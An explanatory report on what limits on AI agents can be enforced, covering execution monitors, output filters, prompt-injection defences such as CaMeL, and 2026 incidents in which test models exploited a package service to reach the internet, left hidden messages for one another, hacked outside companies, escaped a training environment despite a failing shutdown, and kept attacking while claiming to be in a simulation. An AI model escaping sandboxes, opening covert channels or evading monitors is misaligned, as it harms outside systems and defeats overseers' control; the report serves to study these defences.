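The company can avoid much of this difficulty by letting a program run and blocking a forbidden action when the program attempts it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies this method can enforce. An execution monitor watches a program's steps and stops the program if the next step would break the policy. It sees only what has happened so far in one run, so it can enforce a policy only under these conditions:

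- Each run complies or not by itself, without comparison with other runs that the program might have had.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing later can repair it.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks any attempt to send in the second. The company could use this rule to make its agent fetch all packages before opening the repository. The monitor can enforce the rule without predicting whether the agent will try to send something later, but its designer has to identify every way of sending a message, including obscure ones.

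A monitor cannot exactly enforce the policy "package requests reveal nothing about the repository". Whether a request reveals anything depends on what the agent would have requested if the repository had been different, which a single run doesn't show. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding requests after the agent reads the repository, but this also blocks harmless requests.

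Some safety properties are also beyond a monitor's control. For example, a monitor can't enforce "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the server", because it can stop a program but can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, later refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), compared monitoring with two other methods.

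| Method | What it does | A policy it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Accepts or rejects a program before it runs | The program stops within 100 steps |
| Execution monitoring | Intervenes during the run | The program never writes to the disk's boot sector |
| Program rewriting | Changes the program before it runs | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

Static analysis can exactly enforce only decidable policies. A policy against writing to the boot sector is undecidable, because a program might write there only if some calculation finishes, and no analysis can determine for every program whether it will. A monitor can still enforce the policy by blocking the write when the program attempts it.

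A monitor cannot enforce the secret file policy. To comply, an untrusted program that can list the file's folder must behave exactly as it would if the file were absent, and comparing those two behaviours may never finish. A rewriter avoids the comparison by changing the listing command to leave out the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer learn that it exists. The company gets a similar result when it gives its agent a sandbox without other customers' files, and nobody has to determine which programs would have misused them.

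Program rewriting also has limits, and Hamlen and colleagues give an example of a policy it cannot enforce. They also corrected Schneider's account of monitors by requiring that a monitor be able to intervene in time. Suppose a program signals that it has finished with a resource, and the system gives the resource to another program. If the first program then uses the resource again, the monitor detects the violation too late to undo the handover.

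Timing matters for AI agents because many of their actions are irreversible. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studied gates that check an agent's tool calls before they take effect. Such a gate can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient, or stop all messages after a user withdraws permission. It cannot guarantee that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because it cannot reverse a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment may stop an agent that would have confirmed it.

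Ray's third example is a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. A gate could enforce this if it could recognise personal data, but it has to rely on a classifier that makes mistakes. An expressive policy language can also reintroduce undecidability. Ray shows that if policies may use two counters that go down as well as up, no procedure can determine for every policy whether it is trivial. Such a procedure does exist for a simpler language that covers spending limits and withdrawn permissions.

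### Building the limits into the architecture

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) argues that developers should build checks on a program's actions into how it acts, instead of adding them afterwards. One boundary encloses everything a system can do, and the other encloses everything its rules cover. The danger is in actions that the system can take but its rules don't cover. McCann gives the example of an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web. If a filter checks only the emails, the agent can leak a database record by putting it in a web address.

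McCann's remedy is a programming language that can express any calculation but has no command for acting on the outside world. To act, a program produces a finite description of the action. A separate component checks the description and either carries out the action or refuses. In the version described in *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026), this component also records every decision and can refer a request to a person. No general method can decide whether a program will ever request an address that is not on a given list, but checking the address in a single request against the list is easy. McCann reports 454 machine-checked theorems in support of the design.

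McCann's design is a reference monitor in which the language itself ensures that no action bypasses it. McCann acknowledges that operating systems and databases already separate requests from execution. The design is good, but *The Two Boundaries* overstates the case against the alternatives. It argues from Rice's theorem that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will break a policy. A monitor that intercepts the action doesn't need to predict it, and McCann's own design depends on this. Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to a filter that judges one finite piece of text. Such filters fail because nobody can specify exactly what counts as harmful text, as McCann also notes.

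The coding agent would still need a sandbox because it has to test ordinary packages. Many of these call the operating system directly, so the language's guarantee does not cover them. The component can check that the agent is allowed to submit a code change, but that check does not show whether the code is harmful.

### Self-modification and newly written code

If a monitor already treats every request as hostile and the agent cannot modify it, the agent's changes to itself don't weaken the boundary guarantee. Gumbau Mezquita's argument about certificates and self-modification therefore doesn't affect that guarantee, but it does affect certificates that cover the agent's own behaviour. A company that wanted those certificates would have to wait for a new proof after each change to the agent, and some safe improvements might never get one.

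Newly written code comes closer to meeting the theorems' conditions. The agent can write any program, and an attacker who plants text in a package may influence which one it writes. The company's reviewing tool may therefore have to check programs designed to defeat it, much like the self-referring programs in the proofs. While the code runs on the company's server, a monitor can limit the damage without determining what the code will do. Once a programmer accepts the change, the code runs on other machines with other permissions, and the monitor no longer controls it.

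Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem about superintelligence does not cover a box that also blocks some harmless actions, and such a box would still be useful for many tasks. Their argument that these restrictions would remove the benefits of superintelligence concerns usefulness, not computability. It may be correct for an AI that has to act freely in the world, but it is weak for an agent that only needs to read a repository and propose changes.

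### What survives for the coding agent

No impossibility theorem prevents the company from guaranteeing that its agent connects only to the proxy. This guarantee depends on the kernel, the sandbox and the proxy, and on every connection passing through them. Secrecy is harder to guarantee, because a monitor must block some harmless package requests to ensure that none reveal secrets.

The company would most like to have a tool that approves every harmless code change and rejects every harmful one. The impossibility claim correctly rules out such a tool for programs in general, even with an exact definition of "harmful". The company can have a tool that rejects every change the tool cannot prove free of a specified fault, such as a memory error. Haider's claim that nobody can fully predict an advanced AI also holds, but it does not rule out firm limits on what the AI can reach.

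More capable AI will not overturn these results, because Turing's proof covers every mechanical procedure, however intelligent. But such AI could make them matter less by finding proofs for more of the programs that people write. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small test language. Checks that never gave a wrong verdict certified 98.2% of them for the ban on a forbidden action. For the secrecy rule, the checks certified only 42.6% of the programs whose correct classification was known. If a similar test on real code changes showed that nearly all the harmless ones could be proved free of the faults that matter, the company would lose little by rejecting every change without such a proof.

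A discovery about hardware could change the answer in the other direction. The boundary guarantee would fail, even though every theorem behind it would still be true, if programs on every available processor could affect the outside world without making any request that a monitor can detect.

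## What can be guaranteed about a model's own outputs

A monitor can stop the coding agent from contacting an unlisted address, but a harmful code change leaves through the same permitted interface as a good one. To rule out harmful changes, the company would need a guarantee about what the model writes, for example that it never plants a security hole or never obeys instructions from a stranger.

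### Too many prompts to test

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens (about two pages of text), which is far too many to test. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but a tester can't skip them, because attackers have used gibberish to make models misbehave.

Real prompts can be much longer. Vassilev (2025) points out in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that Earth does not have enough resources to test every prompt that fits in a current model's context window, the text it can take in at once. Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so testing a prompt once shows only one of the possible replies.

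A proof can cover infinitely many cases without testing each one, as the proof about the proxy's loop did. But that loop was a few lines of readable code, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read as rules. Many developers therefore leave the model as it is and filter its inputs and outputs.

### When a perfect filter can exist

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out when a filter can be both sound and complete. They define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a program that always finishes and either blocks or passes each output. If the model can produce any finite string, a sound and complete guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable.

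A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever contact an unlisted address is undecidable, by a version of Rice's theorem. A ban on exactly the false statements of arithmetic is also undecidable. For an undecidable policy, every sound guard, meaning one that refuses all forbidden outputs, must also refuse infinitely many permitted ones. If it refused only finitely many, a program could combine the guard with a list of those mistakes and judge every output correctly, which would make the policy decidable. By the same argument, a guard that passes every permitted output must also pass infinitely many forbidden ones.

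Infinitely many mistakes can still be rare in ordinary use, and Amer and colleagues describe several cases in which strong guarantees remain possible:

- **Outputs of limited length.** If the model can write at most n characters, the set of forbidden outputs is finite, so a perfect guard exists. For an undecidable policy, however, no general procedure can construct the right guard for every n.
- **Actions that a monitor can see and stop.** A monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions. It can't do so when the harm lies in delivering a text that belongs to an undecidable set, which is the company's difficulty with code changes.
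- **Few mistakes on average.** Take a finite set of outputs that covers more than 99% of what the model writes in normal use. A guard that passes the permitted members of this set and blocks everything else is sound, and it wrongly refuses less than 1% of outputs. Somebody still has to find out which members are permitted.

If prompts have a limited length, the number of possible prompts is finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect filter, although it would be far too long to write down. This also counts against a stronger claim by Vassilev, who extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some adversarial prompts will evade any set of guardrails, even when the context window is finite. The proof shows that a checker can't verify every true statement about how long a program must be to output a given prompt, but a filter can block a prompt without verifying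 any such statement.

A low average error does not limit the harm from attackers. Suppose that they make up a share α of users, get a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ each time. The expected loss per use is then at least

α × σ × λ

If 1 user in 1,000 is an attacker who succeeds half the time and causes $100,000 of damage, the average damage is $50 per use, however well the guard works for everyone else. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a policy state which error rate is acceptable, under what use and against which adversary.

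They also warn that refusing more outputs is not always safer, since a refused output may contain a warning or a remedy. A guard that blocked every description of a security hole would prevent the coding agent from reporting one.

### When a filter is weaker than the model

Even where a perfect filter exists, it may take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The theorem makes these assumptions:

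- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a chosen amount of computation to solve, and their security rests on unproved but widely studied cryptographic assumptions.
- The filter's builders can query the model, but the filter has no access to its weights or internal workings in use.
- There are many possible innocent prompts, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them.

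Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, even ones that run longer than the model. In that theorem, they choose both the model and the standard of harm, and the filter has no access to that standard. They also show that filters that rewrite suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them can fail.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in these proofs are contrived. The theorems show that some possible models defeat every filter of the stated kind, but not whether any model in use does. They still rule out a general guarantee that a filter that uses less compute than the model can make every untrusted model safe. A company could use a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues point out that it would then need a reason to trust the filter.

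They conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. This is too broad if safety includes limits on where an agent can connect. They note that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, and it is easy to check whether an address is on a list.

### Proofs about the network itself

Someone who has a neural network's weights can use a verification tool to try to prove that the network's output meets a given condition for every input in a given set. The usual example is an image classifier, where the goal is to prove that the label stays the same however an attacker alters the image, provided no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Researchers call this certified robustness.

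One method is to calculate with ranges. Suppose part of a network computes 2x − y and replaces any negative result with zero. If x is between 0.9 and 1.1, and y is between 0.4 and 0.6, the result must be between 1.2 and 1.8. The tool passes such ranges through each layer until it has a range for the final answer.

This method is sound but incomplete, because the ranges don't record how values depend on each other. For x − x, the tool would report a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always 0. Such errors can build up over many layers. A complete tool avoids them by treating zero and positive as separate cases for each uncertain unit, but k uncertain units can produce 2ᵏ combinations.

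Randomised smoothing copes better with large networks because it only needs to run them. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, and p is more than half, then no change to the input smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The tool estimates p from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence.

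A filter on prompts can have a comparable certificate. Suppose the filter correctly flags a harmful request, and an attacker tries to disguise the request by adding up to 20 tokens at the end. The filter can check the full prompt and the 20 shorter versions made by deleting its last tokens one at a time. One of these versions is the original request, so the filter will flag it whatever the attacker added. The certificate doesn't cover rephrased requests. Checking 21 versions also gives the filter more chances to reject an innocent prompt.

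All of these certificates start from a known input and cover limited changes to it. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) states that sound verification of large language models is generally considered infeasible because of their size. Existing verification tools also assume that a network always gives the same output for the same input, whereas a language model can reply differently each time.

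### Bounds on the chance of a bad reply

BEAVER calculates bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a particular prompt will pass a given check. Working on one prompt at a time makes this verification feasible for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. BEAVER builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and applies the check to each finished reply. Suppose finished replies with a total probability of 0.70 pass the check and others with a total of 0.12 fail it. The remaining 0.18 belongs to replies that BEAVER has not yet resolved. The probability of a passing reply is then at least 0.70 and at most 0.88. These bounds are certain, and they tighten as the tree grows.

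Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the model's reply passes a check with probability at least 0.9, and risky otherwise. In one experiment, they asked five models to complete C or C++ code under system prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and checked the replies for known insecure patterns. The table shows the results for 300 prompts.

| Model | Proved risky | Proved safe | Undecided |
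|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. In a separate test for toxic text, it proved that up to 7.6 times as many prompts were risky as a method that samples replies did with the same budget. The sampling method proved fewer because it can draw the same reply more than once, and repeats add no information.

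Wadhwa and colleagues also used the method to show a weakness in judging a model by its written reasoning. They looked at cases where a model's reasoning contained draft code that passed the security check. For 22% of these drafts from one model and 49% from another, they proved that the final answer had more than a 10% chance of failing the check.

These bounds fall well short of the conduct guarantee the company wants. A prompt that counts as safe may still produce insecure code up to 10% of the time, while the company wants at most 1 harmful change in 1,000 tasks. Replies in the code experiment were at most 32 tokens long. A typical code change is much longer, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length. BEAVER also needs the model's token probabilities, and the bounds hold only for one way of sampling from them. The check can miss an insecure pattern that nobody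 has listed.

The largest gap is the assumption that the verifier knows the prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues extend their results to a distribution of prompts by verifying a random sample. They found, with 95% confidence, that at least 27% of the prompts in the code distribution were risky for every model. Moon and Varshney mention two related statistical methods. C³LLM estimates the risk in conversations with several turns, and Lumos is a language for describing distributions of prompts and certifying models on them. But the coding agent's prompt includes text from packages, and an attacker who writes that text chooses it deliberately instead of sampling it from such a distribution.

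### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection is a good test of what anyone can guarantee about a model's decisions. Developers have trained models to ignore instructions in documents, marked untrusted text so that models can recognise it, and used other models to filter it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which attackers who adapted to these defences got past twelve of them, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks.

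Another approach is to limit what a deceived model can do. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in this design and built CaMeL to fix it.

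Suppose that a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request like this:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder to it.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When it fetches the email, it labels the text with where it came from and who may read it.
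3. The quarantined model extracts an address from the email. The interpreter labels this address as untrusted too, because it came from untrusted text.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the policy requires a trusted recipient and the address is unknown, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads the email. The instruction can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, which was the flaw in Willison's original design. The labels and the policy check are meant to catch this. The guarantee therefore doesn't require the quarantined model to resist the attack. It depends on the interpreter and the policy, much as containment verification depends on the agent framework.

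For the coding agent, this would stop a comment in a package from adding a tool call to the plan. The comment could still influence the code that the quarantined model writes after reading the package. A policy could require a human to review any change derived from an untrusted package, but the labels can't show whether the change is harmful.

### What the protection costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, three times with each of two models. Without attacks, the agents completed 67% and 71% of the runs with CaMeL's policy checks off, and both completed 37.5% with the checks on. A few attacks succeeded with the checks off, but none succeeded in any completed run with them on.

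Separating the two models reduces task success even when the checks are switched off. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on industrial maintenance tasks shared among several agents, with no policies set. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model has to write its plan before the data has been read, so it cannot change course, as an ordinary agent can, when a file contains something unexpected.

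Policy checks can also block actions that the user wants. For example, a user may want an agent to pay the amount stated in a bill, even though the bill is untrusted information. A strict policy blocks the payment whether or not anyone has tampered with the bill. If the user has to approve each such action instead, Willison notes that people who see many requests may start approving them without reading. Users also have to write the policies and keep them up to date.

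CaMeL can also be slow. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than simple filters in the same test, because the privileged model has to write whole programs.

### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL's designers based their argument for its security on its structure and did not prove a theorem about the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a 2025 paper on using the system in companies, objects that even restricted Python has features that make it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow.

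Garby and colleagues found cases where CaMeL's guarantee of confidentiality failed even though its models were properly separated. In some programs, the interpreter did not keep track of a value's origin, so private data could influence a message without triggering the policy. CaMeL also reruns failed programs from outside the part that tracks information, so repeated failures could gradually reveal a secret.

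LLMbda is a small programming language in which every value carries a label and every step of a computation updates the labels. A Lean proof shows that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of what a trusted observer sees, except by preventing the program from finishing. The theorem covers every program in the language that doesn't explicitly declare untrusted data acceptable, including programs that a model writes during a run. It applies to the interpreter that actually calls the model.

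An agent can make such a declaration, called an endorsement, while planning, before it reads any untrusted data. This recovers much of the lost usefulness. With the protection always on, the tested agent completed 75% of banking runs with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file described. When the user has asked the agent to obey a file, tracking where an instruction came from can't show that it is malicious.

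The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that text one agent treats as untrusted data can reach another as part of its instructions. They proved that this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, under a mild assumption about what users can request.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection. Untrusted data can still determine which planned branch an agent takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues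 say their interpreter inherits the tracking gap that Garby and colleagues found.

CaMeL checks each action as it happens, so it may block a plan only after most of the work is done. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) added a check of the whole plan before it starts. The tool converts the plan into a finite-state machine, treating each loop as free to repeat or exit. It can then search every path for a violation of a rule such as "disconnect a computer only after someone approves". Simplifying the plan this way makes the check decidable, but may cause the tool to reject some safe plans.

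CaMeLoT could express 22 of the 28 security policies that Nikolaou and colleagues took from CaMeL. The other six depend on facts that are unknown until the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file. CaMeL completed 49 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, with a fairly weak planning model and no attacks. Another 22 tasks failed under both CaMeL and CaMeLoT because the plan would not have done what the user wanted, which no security check can fix.

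The evidence is least encouraging for agents that use a command line, as the coding agent does. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a control based on CaMeL's principle on such agents and found no measurable improvement in security. The control only checked commands and was not the full CaMeL system, so this doesn't show that CaMeL itself would fail. But a single command can start a program that does many things, and labels on the command's text reveal little about what the program does.

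### What would show whether these methods scale

Better planning should reduce the performance lost by separating the two models, and the smaller losses for the strongest models suggest that it already does. The loss from the policy checks may not shrink in the same way. Both models that Garby and colleagues tested completed 18 of 48 runs with the checks on, which suggests that the policies, more than the models' abilities, made many of the tasks impossible. This evidence is thin because it comes from only 16 tasks. A larger trial could run the strongest current models on everyday work with realistic policies, and count both the completed tasks and the approvals that users had to give. If the models still completed far fewer tasks with the checks on than with them off, better models alone would not make the method practical.

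Such a trial would also need attackers who know how the defence works and can change their methods, because fixed attacks have made weak defences look strong. A trial of the coding agent would have to include the full command line and several cooperating agents.

Whether bounds on a model's replies are practical depends mainly on how the computation they require grows with the length of the reply. If a tool could resolve all but 0.1% of the probability for code changes of several thousand tokens, it could support the company's target of 1 failure in 1,000 for a known prompt and a fixed check. To protect against planted text too, the tool would have to cover every text an attacker might put in a package, and no method tested on large language models has come close to doing this.

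## How isolation held against capable models in 2026

No method can yet guarantee what a model will write when an attacker controls part of its prompt, so the company depends heavily on the boundary around its agent. In 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic got past boundaries of this kind and reached other organisations' systems. Most of these models were being tested for hacking ability, without the safeguards used in released products, to measure their full abilities. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how well isolation works on its own than of how often an ordinary product breaks out.

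### The package service as a way out

OpenAI ran each test in its own container. Some tests needed ready-made software packages, which OpenAI supplied through an internal service, similar to the coding agent's proxy, to keep the containers from contacting public package sources. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in this service and reached the public internet from 8 July.

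Between 11 and 13 July, the models broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for material that would help them with their tests. They downloaded four private code repositories and reached a limited amount of internal data. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

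Several boundaries failed. Agents gained full control of the virtual machine running their containers. OpenAI's network controls blocked a direct attempt to reach the internet, but the tests needed a package service that could reach it.

The service also undermined the isolation between tests, because agents left messages for one another in it from May onwards. At first they didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this, since OpenAI had given them all the same login. In Lampson's terms, the service was a storage channel. OpenAI restricted it on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages in it, which supports Lampson's doubt that anyone could find every channel.

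OpenAI was in effect relying on the package service as a reference monitor for package requests. The service failed at least two of Anderson's three requirements, because agents could tamper with it and, as a commercial product with many features, it was far too large for anyone to analyse completely.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

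| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The tests went on |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity | Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | An alert followed the package service's collapse under the agents' traffic | Staff took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
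| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its internal systems | OpenAI linked it to Hugging Face the next day and began containment |

The first sign came about six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, and the June alert two weeks before. Eight days after the intrusion began, OpenAI noticed the activity that led it to discover the intrusion. Hugging Face had already announced a break-in by then. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

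An alarm about hacking is easy to dismiss during a test of hacking ability. Alderson, a software commentator, suggests under the heading "Detection is not containment" that OpenAI and Anthropic were both struggling with the number of false alarms from their monitoring. Alderson also does not consider a problem largely solved when 1 attack in 500 still succeeds. That rate offers little protection against an agent that can try thousands of times.

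OpenAI already had better monitoring, but it did not cover these tests. OpenAI had concentrated it on models that its own staff used and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the greatest risks, and had not applied it to every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI later concluded that its product guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, but it made that judgement in hindsight about a known case. An alarm would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the staff who received the June alert let the test continue.

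### The August changes and the September escape

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored these workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

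In August, OpenAI described new requirements for its research environments:

- Any workload that runs code written by a model needs a stronger sandbox. So does software that an attacker could take over through the model's output.
- A single compromised workload or supporting service must not be enough to give an agent access to the internet or other internal networks.
- Engineers should remove shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduce the permissions that accounts hold permanently.

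The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. This takes considerable computing power. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

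On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reported that the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff halted the run by hand two and a half hours later.

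Detection had improved from days to minutes, but the response was still too slow. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. At one megabit per second, a model could send out about 1.1 gigabytes in two and a half hours. That is a tiny fraction of a two-terabyte weights file but more than 20 times the size of a 50-megabyte repository.

OpenAI paused training, testing and any use of its most capable models with tools. According to TechSpot, work was to resume once OpenAI had validated its fixes and finished further adversarial testing. It decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and instead planned a new training run with improvements to alignment.

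Some earlier incidents came to light only in September, so the known incidents are a minimum. TechSpot reported that in June an agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and that the authorities heard about it three months later. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records.

### Offline environments and a faster halt

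OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a more drastic change: OpenAI now trains and tests its most advanced models in offline environments that it builds for the purpose. An offline environment removes the kind of exit that agents used in July, whereas a filter or a proxy has to work correctly every time. The main disadvantage of an offline environment is that people have to anticipate what a task will need, as they do with Lampson's masking.

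OpenAI surrounded these environments with several layers of isolation, then had its strongest models attack them. The attacking agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The same three kinds of boundary had failed in July, but this time they failed in a test meant to find such weaknesses. The results are a good reason to keep testing and to doubt that any one layer would hold.

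OpenAI extended the approach in November, two months after proposing safety cases for training runs. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that training now runs without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A separate mechanism stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

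At one megabit per second, a model could send about 4 megabytes in those 35 seconds. A shutdown that fast would do little to protect a password, but it would greatly limit a longer theft or attack. The 35 seconds begin with the shutdown order, so the total delay also depends on how quickly the monitoring detects a problem and, where a person has to decide, on how quickly that person acts. The September shutdown failed when OpenAI needed it, so regular drills would be better evidence than the design that a shutdown will work.

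Extra layers help much less if one flaw can defeat several of them, for instance because they rely on the same kernel. OpenAI's rule about surviving a single compromise addresses this problem, but its attacking agents can only find cases where the rule fails, not prove that it always holds.

### Internet connections left open by mistake

Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. These incidents had a simpler cause, a configuration mistake that left the internet connection open. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but there was no network boundary to stop them.

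Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, so an attack on outsiders from a supposedly offline test went unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further case as serious.

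The models behaved differently once online. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised that the systems were real, but it carried on in most reruns from points in the same transcript. Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst, publishing harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

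Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It has since hardened them, added monitoring, and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without safeguards.

It also checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. The new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. Another set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Isolating a machine by disconnecting its cable doesn't depend on judging such claims correctly.

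### Siren

If a sandbox may have a hole, it matters whether the model inside will use it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic now tests this before releasing a model. Siren gives a model routine work in a sandbox that Anthropic has deliberately weakened, and places something useful just outside.

*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Siren has 26 weakened sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines. Each scenario gives the model a software development or operations task and baits it with a file, a credential or an imitation internet service that would make the task easier. The instructions never give the model permission to leave the sandbox, and some add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Combining these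 elements gives more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, which Anthropic ran on six models without product safeguards. A stronger outer sandbox kept the tests away from real systems, according to the Chinese report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

Siren distinguishes between reaching outside (or trying to), using what is there, and using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Anthropic calls the last of these "misaligned use". The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Anthropic has not fully explained the improvement but thinks that training models to respect boundaries may have contributed.

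Simple changes to the instructions and tools had large effects on how often models reached outside:

| Change | Effect on reaching outside |
|---|---|
| Name the type of sandbox and list six rules, including one to stop and report when the task needs something the model was not given | 68% to 96% lower |
| Remove text that gives the model broad authority over its machine or tells it to search thoroughly | 23 to 26 percentage points lower in five of the six models |
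| Provide a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox | 7 to 33 percentage points lower |
| Remove deadlines and warnings about cost | A change of at most 6 percentage points |

Anthropic also combined the rules and the reporting tool with auto mode, a product feature that checks an agent's actions before they run. With all three in place, models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

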